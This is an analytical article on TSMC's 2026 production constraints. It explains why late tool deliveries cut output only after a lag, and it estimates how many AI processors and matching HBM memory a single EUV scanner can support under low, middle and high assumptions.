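Wei was also worried about water, which fabs use in huge quantities to clean wafers. Taiwan's government restricted water use during a severe drought in 2021, and it is now linking reservoirs to make supply more stable. A drought would reduce output from the tools TSMC already has, and buying more tools would not help. But heavy rain had partly refilled southern reservoirs by the time Wei spoke, and there is no sign that a water shortage reduced TSMC's output in 2026.

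Power for data centres is a more serious concern. In June, Wei listed it among the bottlenecks (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). TSMC was already checking that data centres would be ready for its chips. If power had already become the main limit, customers should have been asking TSMC to slow down, but in December they were still asking for more wafers. Their requests are imperfect evidence, because a company that fears a shortage may buy chips before it has anywhere to put them.

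### Why late tools reduce output later

TSMC made most of the wafers it sold in 2026 with tools it had installed in earlier years. A machine that arrives late in 2026 affects output only after engineers have installed and qualified it and used it to make finished chips.

TSMC's second Arizona fab was due to receive tools from the fourth quarter of 2026, and the company is aiming for 3-nanometre output there in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). That puts six to twelve months between the first tools and output. The third fab is due to receive tools from September 2027, so if it takes as long, production would begin between March and September 2028.

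Large sales come some time after volume production starts. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, but two quarters later N2 brought in only 3% of wafer revenue. An advanced wafer usually spends three or four months in the fab, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. Tools that reached Arizona in November 2026 may therefore produce few finished AI processors before the end of 2027.

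The output lost to a delay also builds up slowly. Suppose a new fab's output should climb steadily from zero to 20,000 wafers a month over a year, but its tools arrive three months late. In the first six months after the planned start, the fab makes 22,500 fewer wafers than planned. By the time it reaches full output, the loss is 60,000 wafers, or three months of full production.

Some tools affect output much sooner. TSMC can start using a new tester within weeks if a suitable test program is ready, and the chips it tests may already be finished. Adding packaging tools to an existing plant also takes less time than building a new fab. A shortage of testers in July 2026 could have delayed AI processors that summer, whereas a shortage of scanners would mainly have reduced output in 2027 or later. So if late tools reduced the number of AI chips made in 2026, they were probably packaging or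 testing tools.

This is why TSMC could report both a tool shortage and rapid growth. In July it expected revenue to grow slightly more than 40% in 2026, and in October it raised the forecast to 44%. Third-quarter revenue rose 16% from the second quarter, more than the 12% TSMC had predicted. 何 reports that October revenue was 59.7% higher than a year earlier in Taiwan dollars.

Revenue grows faster than the number of chips because newer wafers sell for more. If price increases and the shift to newer nodes raised average revenue per wafer by 15%, revenue growth of 44% would require only 25% more wafers. The number of AI chips could have grown by more than 25% if they received a larger share of wafers.

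Fast growth also does not prove that tools were plentiful, since TSMC might have grown by 50% with more of them. Growth in 2026 reflects earlier investment, so it is a poor guide to how many chips TSMC will be unable to make in 2027 because tools arrived late in 2026.

### How many AI processors depend on one scanner

A rough calculation shows how much a missing EUV scanner could matter when scanners are the binding constraint:

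wafers per month = rated wafers per hour × hours in the month × efficiency ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

ASML rates the NXE:3800E, a recent low-NA model, at 220 wafers an hour, and a 30-day month has 720 hours. Efficiency accounts for maintenance, idle time, and the difference between the rated speed and the speed in a real fab. ASML measures the rated speed with a fairly low dose of light, but chipmakers often need a higher dose to print a clean pattern, which slows the machine.

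TSMC does not publish its efficiency or its number of EUV exposures. Trade press estimates for its N3 processes range from about 19 to 25 exposures per wafer. With an assumed efficiency of 60% and 20 exposures:

220 × 720 × 0.60 ÷ 20 ≈ 4,750 wafers per month

Nvidia's H100 chip has an area of 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure. About 64 chips of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, excluding incomplete ones at the edge. If 70% are good enough to sell, each wafer yields about 45. Nvidia's more recent processors join two such chips in one package. If 5% of packages fail during assembly, a wafer yields about 21 processors, and one scanner supports about 100,000 a month.

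| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Wafers per month | 1,900 | 4,750 | 5,940 |
| Share of chips good enough to sell | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Processors per month | 35,000 | 100,000 | 144,000 |

The result varies by a factor of four, mostly because of the assumed efficiency. On the middle assumptions, if a scanner arrives three months late, TSMC would eventually make 300,000 fewer AI processors. That is an upper limit for those assumptions, because it assumes that every other tool, material and worker is available and that the scanner is used only for AI processors. The estimate also excludes the CPUs and networking chips that AI servers need.

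The largest omission is memory. If each processor needs eight HBM stacks of 12 memory chips each, then making 100,000 processors a month takes 9.6 million memory chips. About 530 chips of 120 square millimetres fit on a wafer. If 60% of them end up in working stacks, memory makers need to process about 30,000 wafers a month, more than six for every processor wafer.

A memory wafer needs far fewer EUV exposures than a processor wafer, but there are so many more memory wafers that they need more exposures in total. At four exposures per wafer, the memory takes about 121,000 scanner passes a month, compared with 95,000 for the processors. For each scanner TSMC uses to make the processors, the memory makers therefore need 1.3 to make the matching memory. Counting the scanners at both TSMC and the memory makers, each one supports about 44,000 complete processors a month in the middle case and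 18,000 in the low case.

ASML expected to ship about 65 low-NA scanners in 2026. These could eventually support between 1.2 million and 2.9 million additional AI processors a month if chipmakers used all of them for AI processors and HBM in the right proportions. Many of the scanners will instead print chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The number of AI processors that scanners can support therefore depends on how chipmakers use them as well as on how many ASML can build.
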